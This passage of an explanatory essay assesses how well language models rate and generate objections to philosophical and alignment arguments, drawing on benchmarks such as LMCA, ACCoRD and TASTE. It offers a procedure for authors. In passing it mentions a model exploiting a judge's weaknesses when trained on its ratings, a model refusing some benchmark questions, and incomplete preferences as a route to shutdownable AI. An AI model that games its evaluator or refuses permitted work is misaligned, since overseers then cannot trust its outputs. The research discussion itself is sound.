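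Suppose the same position has a third critique, which the expert scored at 0.80. A model that ranks this critique first but swaps the other two has an average error of 0.02 / 3, or about 0.007. A model that ranks it last but orders the other two correctly has an average error of (0.35 + 0.37) / 3 = 0.24. The measure therefore penalises overlooking the one good objection far more than swapping two mediocre ones, which matches what an author needs from a judge.

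### How models did in 2025

The researchers compared models' ratings with Emery Cooper's on 856 pairs of critiques, using a simple prompt without examples. GPT-5 did best, with a ranking error of 0.080, against 0.173 for random ratings. Since random ratings put about half the pairs in the wrong order, a judge that got every pair wrong would score about 0.35. GPT-5's error was therefore a little under a quarter of the maximum, compared with about half for random ratings.

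The table also gives each model's average loss on the individual scores. This is the weighted average of gaps that Cooper and colleagues used to compare human raters with each other. Lower is better in both columns.

| Judge | Ranking error | Loss on individual scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
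| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 0.312 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked objections better than GPT-5 nano did, but its scores were further from the expert's. This can happen when a judge scores every objection too generously but still puts them in roughly the right order. An author could use such a judge to choose which of ten objections to read first, but could not assume that an objection scored 0.8 is a serious problem.

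Newer models were generally better judges than older ones from the same company, and larger models were better than smaller ones. Cooper and colleagues had wondered whether more capable models might be worse judges, because companies train them to please users and perhaps to avoid questioning widely accepted ideas.

GPT-5 was still clearly worse than a second human. On the critiques that Caspar Oesterheld had also rated, GPT-5's loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.208, compared with Oesterheld's 0.139. GPT-5 also did worse than Alexander Kastner and Chi Nguyen on the critiques each had rated, with losses of 0.204 and 0.211 respectively. Part of GPT-5's loss comes from noise in Cooper's ratings. On the 52 critiques that the raters later discussed at length, the group's final average had a loss of 0.126 against Cooper's first ratings, compared with 0.206 for GPT-5. If the final average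 is close to the truth, even a perfect judge would have had a loss of about 0.126.

These results may overstate how well models follow the arguments. The model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong and have a distinct style. A judge could therefore get many pairs right just by preferring the researchers' prose. That preference wouldn't help an author who has asked a model for ten objections, since all ten would be in the model's style.

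The researchers also made the dataset harder. They had their best model judges rate many model-written critiques, then added some on which the judges disagreed and some that the judges had rated too highly. An ordinary batch of objections might contain fewer such difficult critiques. It is unclear which of the two effects is larger.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026, the headline score for LMCA, which Epoch AI also reports, had changed from the ranking error to the correlation with the experts' ratings described earlier, which has a ceiling of about 85. The correlation can include critiques that are the only ones for their position, which the ranking error has to leave out. Neither score penalises a model for rating every critique too high by the same amount. If the experts gave three critiques 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 and a model gave them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the model's correlation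 score would be 100.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The other two parts, with 20% each, are the decision-theory questions of DTBench and a consistency test called ACCoRD. A model that guessed at random would score 0. Cooper and colleagues put the ceiling for the whole index at around 91, which follows from the ceilings of its parts:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1, as of August 10, 2026. That score combines three abilities, and only the LMCA part tests whether a model can rate objections. Perfect results on the other two parts would contribute 40 points, so Opus 5 must have scored at least (73.6 − 40) / 0.6 = 56 on LMCA. Its actual LMCA score was probably higher, since no model was close to the ceiling on ACCoRD, but the best LMCA scores were still well below 85.

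A model's general reputation is an imperfect guide to how it will do on the index. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but on this one each did worse than another model from the same company. Fable 5 refused to answer some questions, and the researchers used Opus 5's answers for those.

Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027, with the best models scoring too close to its ceiling for the benchmark to separate them well. Those models would then agree with the experts about as closely as the noise in the ratings allows. They would probably also share any blind spots common to the experts, and perhaps some of Cooper's own, since Cooper alone rated most of the critiques.

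LMCA's main limitation for alignment researchers is its mix of topics. Neither the 2025 paper nor the announcement of the index gives separate scores for the AI safety critiques, which were a small minority of the dataset when its makers first offered it to others. A model might judge arguments about free will or voting systems well and still misjudge an argument about deceptive AI, which may depend on details of how companies train their models. A model might also do better on alignment arguments than on the others, since its training data includes a great deal about machine learning. Until somebody publishes separate scores, LMCA is better evidence about philosophical argument in general than about alignment arguments.

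### Consistency as a partial check

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) asks a model several related questions in separate conversations and checks whether the answers can all be true together, so it does not require experts to rate anything. One type of test asks for the probability of a claim A and for the probability that A and another claim B are both true. The answers are inconsistent if the second probability is higher than the first.

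Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that some company's AI system will try to deceive its developers by 2030, and a 40% chance that this will happen and the developers will notice. At least one of these answers is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing how likely deception is. This is useful for conceptual questions, where often nobody can say what the right probability is.

The full dataset contains nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, some on probabilities and others on how a model ranks its preferences. Models wrote them and an automated process checked them, but the index uses only the 567 that the researchers also approved.

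Cooper and colleagues argue that, by default, we should not trust a model's reasoning on a set of questions if its answers are inconsistent. That seems right, but consistent answers are much weaker evidence that the reasoning is good. A model that answered 50% to both questions about deception would pass the test without reasoning about either, and a model with a coherent but badly mistaken view of AI could score 100.

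An author can apply the same test to a draft whose conclusion requires two premises to be true. The author asks a model for the probability of the first premise in one conversation, and for the probability that both are true in another. If the second probability is clearly higher, the model's judgments of the argument are not stable, and its ratings of objections to the first premise deserve little weight.

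### Training a judge on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026, reports an attempt to improve a model's judgement with the LMCA ratings. The researchers used Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download. They prompted it for a single digit from 0 to 9, without the written reasoning that a judge normally gives first, and read off the probability it assigned to each digit. If it gave 50% to 6, 30% to 7 and 20% to 8, they recorded the average, 6.7. When a judge writes out its reasoning first, its score may change from one run to the next.

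This method always gives the same rating for the same text. It also makes training easier because the model can learn from the experts' scores alone. Training a model to reason before scoring would have required experts to write out good reasoning for each critique, which takes much more work. The untrained Qwen model lost little accuracy by answering immediately, with a ranking error of 0.108, compared with 0.100 when it reasoned in writing first.

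The researchers trained the model's probabilities to follow a bell curve centred on the expert's score, so a digit close to that score counted as nearly right. If they had trained only the model's average rating to match the score, the model could have learned to produce a middling rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9.

The researchers split the critiques into a training set and a test set in five ways and trained a separate judge on each split. All five judges did better than the untrained model on critiques they had not seen. Training closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained judges often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one of the five splits, the researchers also trained a judge for longer and tested it on the original English critiques and on Mandarin translations. The table gives that judge's ranking errors.

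| Language | Untrained | 3 passes through the data | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer run halved the English error using only 262 rated critiques, fewer than the 343 in the shorter run. A few hundred examples are unlikely to teach a model philosophy, so the researchers reasonably conclude that it already had much of the ability but wasn't using it. However, the 12-pass result comes from a single split of the data, and the test critiques come from the same dataset as the training critiques. Nobody has yet shown that such a judge would do as well on objections to a new alignment paper.

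### Too much credit for bad objections

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, experts scored 100 critiques at 0.1 or below, which makes them practically worthless. Models wrote 58 of these and people wrote the other 42. The untrained Qwen model gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written ones, but to only 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of the 100 a score that high.

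The percentages amount to about 17 critiques against 4, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The untrained model gave the worthless model-written critiques an average of 0.72 and the worthless human-written ones 0.62. Both averages are far too high, so whatever raised its scores for model-written critiques explains only a small part of the error.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* suggests that the untrained model may have treated the fluency and confidence often found in model-written text as signs of a good argument. Another possible explanation is that the makers of LMCA used model judges to choose which model-written critiques to include, and included some precisely because a judge had overrated them. Those critiques would be unusually likely to mislead judges, for reasons that may have nothing to do with style. The researchers consider this effect fairly weak, partly because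 nobody had selected the critiques to fool Qwen in particular.

If style did mislead the untrained model, training might have taught it only to distrust that style. To check, the researchers had the judges rate reworded critiques. The trained judges kept their advantage over the untrained model, so they had not just memorised the original wording. The result was less clear for the Mandarin translations, where two of the five trained judges did worse than the untrained model. Judging by the table above, longer training might fix this.

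Rewording leaves other superficial features in place, such as a critique's length, the order of its points or how certain it sounds, and a judge might still rely on those. A stricter test would be to change one word in a strong critique so that its argument no longer works, and see whether the score falls. In the Aunt Dahlia example, the good critique attacks the premise that all of her beliefs are true. It would be worthless if it attacked the premise about what she believes, even with the same confidence and nearly the same sentences. Ebadian and colleagues used small edits of this kind to test how models judge experimental designs, but nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for conceptual objections.

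### Using a model to sort objections

The evidence supports using a model to sort objections, provided that the author makes the final judgement. The prompt should include the whole draft, because an objection to one passage may be weak only in light of an answer elsewhere. It should also include the rubric, or at least the question of how much of a problem the objection is for the position and the meanings of scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.

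The prompt should also state what readers already know. One position in LMCA holds that selecting for a deaf child during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critic appeals to "person-affecting" views, on which an act is bad only if it is bad for someone in particular. Many people find such views intuitive, so the criticism looks fairly strong at first, but philosophers know serious objections to them. Cooper and colleagues' raters sometimes disagreed about how much weight to give those objections. An author writing for specialists can tell the model to take such standard objections into account.

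Rated examples also help. Before asking for scores, the author can rate three or four objections to the same draft by hand and include them in the prompt with a short explanation. At least one should sound impressive but fail. Cooper and colleagues found that examples could make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of their worst mistakes, though not all. In the TASTE study, however, past ratings made Opus 5 worse at judging research proposals, so it is worth leaving one hand-rated objection out of the prompt and checking whether the model's score is close to the author's.

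Because scores vary between runs, the author should ask for them at least three times in separate conversations, average the results and use the average mainly to decide which objections to read first. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used three runs each for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.5. Averaging reduces random variation, but if the model makes the same plausible mistake in every run, the average will also be wrong.

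High scores need the most checking, especially when they come with praise for an objection's precision or insight. A reader can check them by asking which premise the objection denies, and whether a defender of the position could accept everything the critic says without giving anything up. The critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument that Opus 4 praised fails this test, because a defender can grant that the word "ought" is there and still keep the premise. Rewording the objection and asking the model again probably won't expose the mistake, because the untrained Qwen model's ratings hardly changed when the researchers reworded the critiques.

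## Getting a model to write objections to a conceptual argument

An author who asks a model for criticism needs it to think of a good objection, whereas a judge only has to recognise one. People usually complain that models' objections to conceptual arguments are generic. The most direct test so far avoided this by having models attack a particular claim with a particular case, but experts still rejected about two thirds of the objections they checked.

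### The Counterexample Game

Philosophy students sometimes play a game in which one player defines a concept, another describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first repairs the definition. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models play it with 20 concepts, including friend, game, expert and lying. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for friend. One copy of a model then looked for a counterexample, another copy revised the definition, and the cycle repeated.

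Claude Opus 4.5 played six ten-round games against itself for each concept and produced 1,200 counterexamples. In 50-round games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random.

A counterexample is valid if the definition covers a case it should exclude, or excludes one it should cover. The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples from the early rounds. On average they accepted 32% as valid, while Opus accepted 60% when it judged the same counterexamples.

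Some cases were easy. One definition described a game as an activity done for fun, and the counterexample was a stressed professional who doesn't enjoy playing poker. Everyone agreed that poker is still a game. Everyone also rejected a counterexample to the idea that neighbours live in "close proximity". It described a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away, but two miles can be close in the countryside. Opus also counted children's make-believe without fixed rules as a game that the definition had missed, but four of the five raters disagreed. Opus had appealed to developmental psychologists and game theorists, and the LMCA rubric gives no credit for appeals to authority.

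The raters often disagreed with each other too. Pairs of raters gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the cases, and Opus matched the raters' majority verdict on 68%. But Opus's disagreements with them went mostly in one direction. The table compares Opus's verdict with each rater's on each case, 300 comparisons in all. The numbers follow from the totals Drucker and Mahowald report.

| | Rater accepted | Rater rejected |
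|---|---|---|
| Opus accepted | 84 | 96 |
| Opus rejected | 12 | 108 |

The raters agreed with 90% of Opus's rejections of counterexamples, but with only 47% of its acceptances. An author could therefore use such a judge to discard objections, but its acceptance of an objection would be weak evidence that the objection is sound.

Repeated criticism did not improve the definitions for long. In the 50-round games, the definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of their accuracy rose slightly over the first two rounds and then levelled off, while its ratings of their conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. Later definitions tended to be lists of special cases, although the models had been instructed not to merely list exceptions. Some conditions kept disappearing and coming back. In Opus's own games, the requirement that an expert understand principles did so about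 four times per game.

The counterexamples also got worse. Even by Opus's lenient standard, 69% of the first counterexamples in its games were valid, but from the sixth round onwards only 17% to 30% were valid. Showing the models the whole history of the game made almost no difference. The definitions stopped becoming more accurate early on, so the decline probably doesn't mean that they had improved and left fewer counterexamples to find. The models had to produce a counterexample in every round, whether or not a good one existed, and when it was invalid they revised the definition to fix a fault it did not have.

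Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the same game, so we don't know whether philosophers would do better over ten quick rounds. Newer models may also do better than Opus 4.5. Some philosophers, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, doubt that a concept such as "game" has an exact definition, in which case nobody could win.

### Model-written critiques in LMCA

LMCA contains objections to whole arguments as well as to single claims. When Cooper and colleagues described the dataset in 2025, models had written 478 of its 951 critiques. We can't infer from the weakness of these critiques how often a model's objections fail in ordinary use, because the researchers picked many of them to be hard for model judges to assess. That selection left out many objections that every judge could see were bad, but favoured bad ones that looked good, so an ordinary batch might be better or worse.

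Cooper and colleagues also noticed that models sometimes seem to make a correct point "by accident". The critique begins well, but the rest shows that the model did not understand the point. Raters disagreed about how much credit to give these critiques. Vague critiques cause a similar problem, because an expert who already knows a good objection can easily read it into the model's words. A less experienced author might get nothing from the same text.

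Cooper and colleagues use critiques that experts have already rated to measure how well models write objections. For example, if a position has three rated critiques, one model writes a fourth, and a second model rates it after reading the rubric and the three earlier critiques with their scores. These examples show the second model what a strong or weak objection to that position looks like. The researchers call the resulting ratings "fairly accurate" but give no figure, and they have not published a ranking of models by how well they write objections. When they announced the dataset earlier, in *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, they had worked extensively on prompts for rating critiques but had only just started on prompts for writing them.

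This method becomes less reliable if people use the judge's ratings to train the model that writes the objections. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* warns that a model rewarded for high ratings would probably learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. An author who generates fifty objections and keeps the one the judge rates highest faces a smaller risk of the same kind, since that objection may just be the one that best exploits those weaknesses.

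### What people who use models report

Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 philosophers at American universities for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*. Those with little experience of language models tried GPT-4 during the interview. None thought that the models then available could reliably help with serious critical thinking. They called the models "bland", "anodyne" and "cowardly", and complained that they stayed neutral and waited for the user to lead. These complaints resemble the charge that models raise generic objections, but they concern models that are now more than two years old.

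The agent-foundations researcher quoted earlier has a different complaint, writing in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* that on novel questions the models "string together words which sound relevant" without making sense. The researcher's collaborator, David Lorell, was still trying to hand work to a model about once a day. In later comments, the researcher reported that Claude Code had greatly sped up their programming, but that they otherwise still used models mainly as a better search engine. The person who asked whether Fable and Sol were better at novel work had noticed no significant difference, but admitted to having become lazy about testing.

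Brendan Phillips gives a more favourable account from research on global health, where many questions are empirical. Phillips's team asked AI models to criticise its work on health programmes, and researchers spent about 75 minutes reviewing the output for each programme. Phillips thought this was worthwhile for subjects the team had studied less, such as syphilis treatment, but not for bed nets or vaccinations, which it knew well. The team had not rigorously compared the results with what researchers would have found by reading the literature themselves.

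These accounts are consistent if models mainly repeat existing objections. A specialist already knows these, but a newcomer may find several useful. An author working outside their speciality might therefore find a model's objections more useful than the agent-foundations researchers did.

Testimony can show whether a tool helped particular people with particular work, but not how often it fails, because people rarely record their prompts or count their attempts. Someone who has stopped expecting useful answers may also stop asking the questions that would reveal an improvement.

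### A worked example: must capable agents maximise expected utility?

The coherence argument, introduced in the first section, concludes that sufficiently advanced agents will act as if they maximise expected utility, because otherwise they would be open to exploitation. Thornley's three-line version puts most of the work into a single premise about "coherence theorems". It is easier to criticise when we split that premise up:

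1. A sufficiently advanced agent would not pursue a dominated strategy in any situation.
2. An agent with incomplete preferences would pursue a dominated strategy in some situation.
3. So would an agent whose preferences are complete but violate one of the other three axioms of expected utility theory.
4. An agent that satisfies all four axioms is representable as maximising expected utility.
5. So a sufficiently advanced agent is representable as maximising expected utility.

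The conclusion follows from the premises. The next table shows what would remain of the argument if one premise failed and the others held.

| Premise | If it fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | Advanced agents might accept dominated strategies, so the conclusion loses its support. |
| 2 | The conclusion holds only for advanced agents with complete preferences. |
| 3 | Advanced agents have complete preferences but might violate another axiom. |
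| 4 | This premise cannot fail, because von Neumann and Morgenstern proved it. |

The three pieces of feedback below are constructed examples, not the output of a real model.

**Constructed feedback A.** "The argument assumes ideally rational agents. Real agents have limited time, memory and information. The author should acknowledge this limitation."

The first thing to check is which premise this objection denies. It can only deny the first premise, but that premise is about sufficiently advanced agents, and its defenders already know that real agents have limits. They expect those limits to matter less as agents improve. The objection is generic because it doesn't specify a limit that would remain or a bad choice that would result.

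A critic could make the objection specific by describing a very capable agent with one inconsistent preference about something trivial that never comes up. The agent leaves the inconsistency alone because fixing it would take more effort than it is worth. This agent is a counterexample to premise 1 as written, but the author could repair the argument by concluding only that advanced agents will approximately maximise expected utility. In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, a reader described a similar agent to argue that hardly anybody had meant the stronger conclusion. Thornley replied that "the relevant situations may not arise" was a different objection from the one in the essay.

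**Constructed feedback B.** "Premise 2 is false because an agent with incomplete preferences is not necessarily exploitable. For example, an agent might be indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollars, so nobody can profit from its lack of a preference."

The first sentence of Feedback B states Thornley's objection, but the example shows that the imaginary critic has not understood it. An agent that is indifferent between the two pots has complete preferences about them, and will prefer whichever one gains a dollar. In Thornley's example of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, adding a dollar to one does not make the agent prefer it, and Thornley uses the term "preferential gap" only for cases like this. Feedback B is right by accident in the sense that Cooper and colleagues describe. An author who read only its first sentence would think the model had found the step the argument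 depends on.

**Constructed feedback C.** "Premise 2 is false. An agent that cannot rank the egg against the album can follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It may trade the egg and a dollar for the album, but it will then refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. It never ends up worse off, so its incomplete preferences do not force it into a dominated strategy."

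This is Thornley's objection with a suitable example. It names a premise and describes an agent, and a defender can't accept the example without changing the premise. The objection is also central, because arguments for the other axioms can't replace the lost premise. Thornley notes that the most careful of these arguments, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume that preferences are complete. They can therefore support premise 3 but not premise 2.

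An author needs to know which replies to a good objection would restore the premise. In another comment on *There are no coherence theorems*, a reader objects that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that the cited theorems do connect sensible behaviour with some form of consistency. Thornley is willing to grant the wider definition, but says the argument still fails. The reader's reply challenges the essay's title more than it helps restore premise 2.

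Gustafsson's reply is more serious. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available. Once the agent holds the album, it can no longer have the egg together with the dollar, so taking the egg alone cannot be irrational. Since the series of trades as a whole is irrational, the first trade must be the mistake. Gustafsson derives a rule about when to refuse such trades, then constructs a series of offers in which an agent that obeys the rule has to lose. He may be right about rationality, but Thornley answers that an argument about AI must predict how advanced agents will behave. It must show that they will ignore the options they have turned down, and an agent that follows the rule in feedback C does not ignore them.

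John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, offer a reply that is about behaviour. They argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by filling in the gaps, so we should expect it to do so. Their example is a committee of two people who share a pizza, each of whom can veto any change. They value the toppings as follows:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
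| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

In a simplified version, half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, which John vetoes. The other half of the time they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, which David vetoes. They end up with mushroom and anchovy equally often, which is worth an average of 1.5 to John and 2 to David. If they agree beforehand to give up these two vetoes, they end up with anchovy and pepperoni equally often, and the averages rise to 2 for John and 2.5 for David. The committee then has a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. If one offer is more common than the other, they can keep the deal fair by letting chance decide whether a veto lapses.

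Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several weak points. They assume that the two members expect the same offers, and plan ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade. The example also relies on a committee that refuses every trade between options it cannot rank. Thornley had already pointed out that an agent that does this can miss a gain. It will refuse to swap the egg for the album, and so never get the chance to swap the album for the egg and a dollar. The rule in feedback C does not require such refusals. The reply is therefore most convincing against agents with incomplete preferences that refuse these trades, and less clearly a defence of premise 2.

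A defender could also settle for the weaker conclusion that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts had argued in 2021, before Thornley's essay appeared. Such a force can exist even if some agents resist it, but the defender still has to show that preferential gaps leave an agent worse off. The pizza example is an attempt to show this. The question matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that this will not work unless somebody finds a way around their argument.

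### A procedure for authors

The steps below aim to get objections like feedback C and to catch those like A and B.

1. State the conclusion in one sentence. The author should do this, because models are worse at it than at finding premises. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, gave models passages from encyclopedia articles on ethics and asked them to recover either the premises or the conclusion of an argument. The models often listed three to six conclusions when there was only one.

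2. Number the premises. If a model helps with this, tell it how many to find. Kierans and colleagues scored each list from 0 to 1, with penalties for both missing and superfluous claims. Stating the number of premises raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.51 to 0.66, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.49 to 0.67. The right answers came from a single annotator, so the scores are rough. Check whether any premise contains several claims, as the one about coherence theorems did.

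3. Ask what falls if each premise fails, assuming that the others hold. Correct the answers before asking for objections. The result is an estimate of centrality for each premise, and nobody has yet written a persuasive objection that might distort it.

4. Attack one premise at a time, each in a new conversation that includes the whole draft. For premise 2, the prompt might be: "Describe an agent with incomplete preferences that never pursues a dominated strategy. State what it chooses at each step and why. Then give the best reply that a defender of the premise could make. If you cannot find such an agent, write that you cannot." Asking for each step exposes mistakes like the one in feedback B. Permission to find nothing matters because the models in the Counterexample Game had to keep producing counterexamples after the good ones had run out. Stop after two or three rounds, and don't add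 an exception to the draft for every case the model invents. It may also help to leave requests for references until later, since Phillips's team got worse critiques when it asked for many citations at the start.

5. Filter the objections with a separate judge, preferably a different model. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, a 2026 essay, suggests using one model to generate ideas and another to attack them, though its author presents this as an untested idea. As before, give the judge the rubric and a few hand-scored objections to the same draft. Objections that the judge rejects can usually go, but the author should read the ones it accepts and work through their examples.

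An author can check whether the procedure works with a particular model by trying it on an old, unpublished draft that they abandoned because of a flaw they now understand. The draft should be unpublished because a model may have learned the objections to a published argument in training. The coherence argument would be a poor test for this reason, since Thornley's essay has been online since 2023. Kierans and colleagues found that models could often recover the conclusions of well-known ethical arguments just as well without the source text.

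## Whether the gap is real and what would explain it

If the common view is right, models should be further from expert level on conceptual work than on empirical work. Raw scores can't show this, because each test has its own scale. A rough remedy is to work out how much of the distance from guessing to expert level a model has covered:

share = (score − chance) / (expert level − chance)

TASTE tests whether models can predict which safety proposals researchers prefer. Chance is 50%, and researchers reach an estimated 77%. Fable 5 scored 60%, which is about 37% of the way from chance to the researchers' level, or (60 − 50) / (77 − 50). On the Conceptual Reasoning Index, guessing scores 0 and the estimated ceiling is 91, so Opus 5's score of 73.6 is about 81% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. At face value, models are closer to expert level on conceptual arguments than on empirical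 research, which is the opposite of the common view.

That conclusion looks much weaker when we look at a single model and include Tampered ML, in which models choose the sounder of two experimental designs. Random guessing would score 25%, because a model has to choose correctly with the designs presented in both orders.

| Test | Opus 5's score | Chance | Top of the scale | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
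| TASTE | 51 | 50 | 77 | 0.04 |
| Tampered ML | 77.9 | 25 | about 90 | 0.81 |
| Conceptual Reasoning Index | 73.6 | 0 | about 91 | 0.81 |

TASTE and Tampered ML both use proposals for experiments, but Opus 5 has covered almost none of the distance on one and about four fifths of it on the other. The type of judgement seems to matter more than whether the subject is empirical.

### Why the shares prove little

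The index and TASTE test different skills. In LMCA, the largest part of the index, a model mostly rates one objection to a text it is given. In TASTE, it ranks whole projects, which requires knowledge that neither proposal contains. The index also includes the decision-theory questions, which the best models answer almost perfectly. On LMCA alone, we know only that Opus 5 scored at least 56 out of a possible 85, or 0.66.

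LMCA and TASTE also differ in how researchers selected their items. For LMCA, they added critiques that model judges had found difficult. For TASTE, Baig and colleagues had Opus 4.6 write 80 proposals for each question, then used several rounds of model grading to narrow these to the best three. The grading had probably removed any proposal that looked poor to a model before the researchers saw the rest. The remaining differences between proposals may be mostly ones that models are bad at seeing, in which case TASTE makes models' judgement look worse than it would on unfiltered proposals.

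The tops of the scales are estimates of different things. The 77% for TASTE measures agreement between researchers. It ranged from 70% to 82% when Baig and colleagues varied which pairs they removed. Fable 5's share would be 0.50 if the top were 70%, and 0.31 if it were 82%. The 85 for LMCA is what the best possible ratings would score, and a second human would probably score less. If two raters' errors were independent and equally large, their ratings would correlate at about 0.85², or 0.72.

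A correlation also isn't comparable with a percentage of correct choices. If two sets of ratings follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, they rank a random pair of items in the same order two thirds of the time. The correlation is halfway from 0 to perfect agreement, but two thirds is only a third of the way from chance (50%) to 100%.

Finally, small changes to a prompt can shift the shares a lot. The headline TASTE scores come from prompting a model to predict a particular researcher's rating. When prompted for its own judgement instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, and its share from 0.04 to 0.44. Fable 5 stayed at 60%, and Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. With only 92 pairs, much of this could be noise, but we can't use a measure this sensitive to the prompt to determine whether models are better at one kind of research than another.

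### Training on checkable tasks

Even if there is no general gap, models are much better at some kinds of criticism than others. The most popular explanation is that this comes from how companies train them. A developer can run a model's code against tests, or check its maths answers against known ones, millions of times, but has no such check for an objection to an argument about future AI. Cooper and colleagues give this as the reason models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify empirically or mathematically.

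Their own index provides some support. The same models score close to the maximum on decision-theory questions with settled answers and well below it on LMCA, although both parts draw on the same kind of philosophy. Still, the decision-theory questions are multiple-choice, so they may just be easier.

In a newer study, *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design an experiment, see the result and design the next one. They measured skill by how much computation a model or human expert needed to reach the same score, so needing half as much counted as twice the skill. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

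Models can therefore choose experiments better than experts when they can use each result to correct their next choice, but they do little better than chance at predicting which proposal researchers will prefer. This fits the training explanation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that feedback during a task helps anyone. Opus 5.5 is also newer than every model with a published TASTE score.

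*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the training explanation. It tests models at points in long tasks where they must choose how to continue. Engineering work usually gives clearer feedback than research, so if the training explanation is right, models should choose better in engineering. Across 14 models, they did so when the questions were constructed one way, averaging 58.1% in engineering and 50.9% in research. When the questions were constructed the other way, they did much worse in engineering, averaging 35.9% against 50.8% in research.

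If training is the main cause of the gap, a little training on expert judgements should help a lot. It did for the Qwen judge in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, although nobody tested whether the trained model also got better at writing objections.

### Public reviews, unclear texts and missing background

Some large machine-learning conferences publish their reviews, so models have probably read many thousands of them. Most astrophysics journals keep theirs private. In their audit, Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in papers from both fields, so their results are a rough test of whether public reviews help models find errors. With detailed instructions, the three single models found a larger share of the errors in the machine-learning papers than in the astrophysics papers, by 14 to 20 percentage points. With a one-sentence request, the difference was at most about 7 points.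 Models have also read more machine-learning papers, and the papers themselves differ between the fields, so the reviews may not be the cause.

Models could also learn bad habits from public reviews. A model trained on thousands of complaints about weak baselines may repeat them even when they don't matter to the paper. Conceptual alignment work also receives public criticism, such as the long comment threads on essays like Thornley's, so the imbalance is probably one of quantity.

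Unclear writing is also a problem for human readers. Baig and colleagues found that in 6% of disagreements about proposals, both researchers found the text confusing. In another 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. Cooper and colleagues suggest that some disputes between LMCA's raters arose because the positions came with too little context.

These two explanations are attractive because an author can act on them. If they are right, a model's criticism should improve when the author defines the key terms and supplies the background, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. A commenter on the announcement of TASTE by Baig and colleagues argues that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough basis for a judgement, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. If so,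 TASTE compares first impressions, and both sides might do better with more time.

### Weak agreement among experts

When experts disagree, some labels will be wrong, so even a perfect judge will score below 100%. This lowers raw scores but shouldn't by itself lower the share. Suppose an expert makes the right choice 90% of the time and a model 70%, so the model's share is 20/40, or 0.5. If a random fifth of the labels are wrong, the expert's measured score falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and the model's to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. The share is then 12/24, still 0.5.

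Random noise therefore can't explain why models have covered so little of the distance on TASTE, but shared preferences among the researchers could. If they all preferred a certain style of project for reasons unrelated to its value, they would agree with each other, and a model that judged only the value would look worse than it was. The ten researchers came from only two organisations, so this is possible.

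Disagreement may also matter indirectly, because developers can't easily train a model on judgements that experts don't share. If so, disagreement is one reason conceptual work gets so little reliable feedback, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Companies mainly use mathematics and code to train models to reason at length. If that skill carried over to conceptual work, models should judge arguments better when they reason for longer. The evidence on this has changed since 2025, though less clearly than it may seem.

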